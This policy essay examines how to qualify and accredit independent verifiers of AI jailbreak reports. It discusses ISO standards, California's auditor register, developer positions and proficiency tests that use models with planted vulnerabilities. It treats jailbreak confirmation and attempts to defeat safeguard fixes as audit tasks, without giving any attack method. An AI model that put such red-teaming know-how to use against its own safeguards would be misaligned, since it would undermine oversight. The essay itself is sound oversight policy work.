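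*ISO/IEC 17020* is for inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and often rely on professional judgment. It would suit a verifier who examines a developer's stored configuration, logs and fix, then decides whether the safeguard does what the developer claims. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has long used assessors accredited to this standard. Their work includes trying to break into the services, so accreditation is compatible with testing by attack.

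*ISO/IEC 42006* is for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which a company controls its use of AI. It requires auditors to understand AI, but the auditors mainly examine documents, interview staff and sample records. A developer could be certified for an excellent written process for handling jailbreak reports and still dismiss a real jailbreak because its grader was poor.

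None of the three certifies skill at confirming a jailbreak. The first two are general standards, and the skill they certify depends on the scope of the accreditation. Somebody would have to write a method for testing jailbreaks and show that it gives correct results. No such method is generally accepted, partly because automated graders are unreliable. An accredited laboratory could also follow a bad method consistently.

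Testing methods can also go out of date. The best way to test a sample for lead changes slowly, but a verifier who was skilled at testing chatbots in 2024 may know little about testing agents that work for hours with tools. Accreditation bodies usually visit only every year or two, so they may not notice such a gap promptly.

A narrow accreditation might work sooner. It could cover repeating a reported jailbreak on a frozen system and grading the result against a written criterion, with a measured error rate for the grader. This is the part of the work that most resembles an ordinary laboratory test. The accreditation would not certify that a laboratory could find new jailbreaks or judge their severity.

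### Is it too early to register auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that no one yet knows how to recognise a good AI auditor. In July 2025, its representative told a Senate committee that the bill was "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and cause distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the existing system for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have proper certification, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct.

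The trade group BSA made a similar objection after Newsom signed the bills, telling MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own regime. The companies in these groups have a reason to prefer delay, since they would have to pay for any audits the law later required, but they may still be right that standards are lacking.

Supporters reply that standards won't appear until someone starts to organise the profession. The Transparency Coalition told the 2025 hearing that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors, and called the bill "a good first step". The Alliance for Secure AI wrote to the Assembly committee that the two bills together would set a baseline for who can credibly evaluate AI and what they should measure. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told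 CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined standard, but she considers the laws a small step in the right direction.

The final laws deal with part of the Chamber's objection. The first draft would have opened the register in January 2027, but the enacted law opens it two years later, a year after the deadline for the IVO criteria. The Chamber also said that the seven-member commission proposed in SB 813 could not have all the expertise it needed. The legislature dropped the commission and told the agency to set up working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

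The criteria due in 2028 apply only to IVOs, but the register covers every auditor of legal compliance. The agency may write further standards of competence for registered auditors, but it doesn't have to. If it writes none, the Chamber's prediction seems likely to come true. Auditors will have to include their registration numbers in their advertisements, and some customers will take the number as proof of skill, even though the agency must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement.

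The register will still be useful even without technical standards. People can report misconduct through it, an auditor's employees have protection if they do so, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer it to the Attorney General. The register will also show how many auditors there are. Waiting for finished standards would also cause problems, because the Illinois audits begin in January 2028 even if no one has agreed by then on what makes a good auditor.

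Developers have moved towards supporting qualifications set by government. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the California bills. OpenAI would prefer federal rules that set uniform standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help fund new ones. Both companies would benefit from a single national standard and from evaluators whose findings a sceptical official would believe.

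### How many capable verifiers there are

Annual audits may not need as many specialists as the trade groups fear. If six developers come under the Illinois law and each audit occupies six specialists for four months, the audits would take 12 person-years of work. METR alone has nearly 50 staff, though they are already busy, and accounting firms could do much of the checking of documents and internal controls.

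The shortage is greater for work that requires skill at attacking models. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Faculty all test or investigate frontier models for outside audiences or developers. There are others, but the list is short, and few cover every kind of risk. Four of these eight are OpenAI's embedded assessors, and a fifth works inside Anthropic. A strict rule on independence from the industry could disqualify most of them.

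A steady flow of jailbreak reports could keep all the verifiers busy. Nobody publishes how many reports developers receive, but suppose six developers each get 200 credible ones a year, and each report takes three days to check properly. Checking them all would take 3,600 working days, or about 16 person-years. Rechecking a random 20% of the developers' own verdicts would take a little over three person-years. A small profession could manage the rechecks within a year or two, and would learn how often developers are wrong.

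Legislators seem to have noticed the shortage. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting only when the government had licensed one with room for another client. Lowering the qualifications would increase supply faster, but it would also admit firms that report no vulnerabilities because they lack the skill to find them, and developers that want a clean report would have a strong incentive to hire those firms.

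### Proficiency tests on planted vulnerabilities

Laboratories in other fields show their skill through proficiency tests. An organiser sends each laboratory the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares their results. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisations that run these tests. A similar test for verifiers could use a frozen model with planted vulnerabilities, as in the suggested trial of access levels. If the model were open-weight, no developer would have to hand over its latest one.

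Each candidate might receive 40 written reports, 20 describing real vulnerabilities in the model and 20 describing techniques that fail. To pass, it would have to judge at least 18 in each group correctly. Separate pass marks matter because a candidate that believed every report would get half the answers right without running a test.

| Share of reports the candidate judges correctly | Chance of passing |
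|---|---|
| 95% | 85% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% (guessing) | Practically zero |

The test would distinguish good verifiers from mediocre ones fairly well, though about one good candidate in seven would fail by bad luck. Allowing retakes would help good candidates, but three attempts would also raise the 80% candidate's chance of passing at least once to 12%. The organiser could reduce both kinds of error by using more reports.

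The candidates should also measure how often some of the jailbreaks work. Laboratories commonly score such measurements with

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the candidate's result, *X* the accepted value and *σ* the expected spread of results. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. Suppose the organiser has run a jailbreak thousands of times and found that it succeeds 14% of the time. For a candidate who makes 50 independent attempts, chance alone gives a *σ* of about 4.9 percentage points. A reported rate of 22% would score 1.6, which is fine. A rate of 30% would score 3.3, and the organiser would look for a fault in the candidate's grader or method.

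The organiser could also test security by giving each candidate slightly different wording for each jailbreak and tracing any leaked prompt to the candidate who received it. This would catch only public leaks, so inspectors would still have to examine how candidates store the material.

Testing candidates on planted vulnerabilities has drawbacks. Planted vulnerabilities may be easier to confirm than real ones, because the organiser knows how they work and can describe them clearly. Candidates would learn what to expect, so the organiser would need new vulnerabilities every year. Passing in cybersecurity would show little about a candidate's ability in biology, where a grader needs different knowledge. A firm's skill also depends on its staff, so a firm that lost its best testers should take the test again before its next case.

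### What would settle the matter

Different verification tasks require different qualifications. A team that repeats a known jailbreak on a stored system needs care and a reliable grader. A team that tries to defeat a fix needs skill at attacking models, and a team that scores severity needs to know what criminals can already do. An auditor of a developer's whole process for handling reports may not need to run a jailbreak. Regulators could define a separate scope for each task, so that a firm could qualify for some and hire specialists for the rest.

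California's agency has until January 2028 to try this. SB 813 sets only the minimum that the agency must consider, so without new legislation the agency could ask applicants who want to verify vulnerabilities for proficiency test results, and could add the security requirement that the law leaves out.

The next step would be to check whether the test predicts accuracy on real cases. Verifiers who passed and those who failed could all keep working, since nobody needs an IVO designation to check a jailbreak for a developer. A second team, unaware of their scores, would repeat a random sample of their cases. If those who passed were wrong 5% of the time and the others 15%, about 140 rechecked cases from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If there were no difference, the agency should stop using the test and use the rechecks to decide who keeps the designation.
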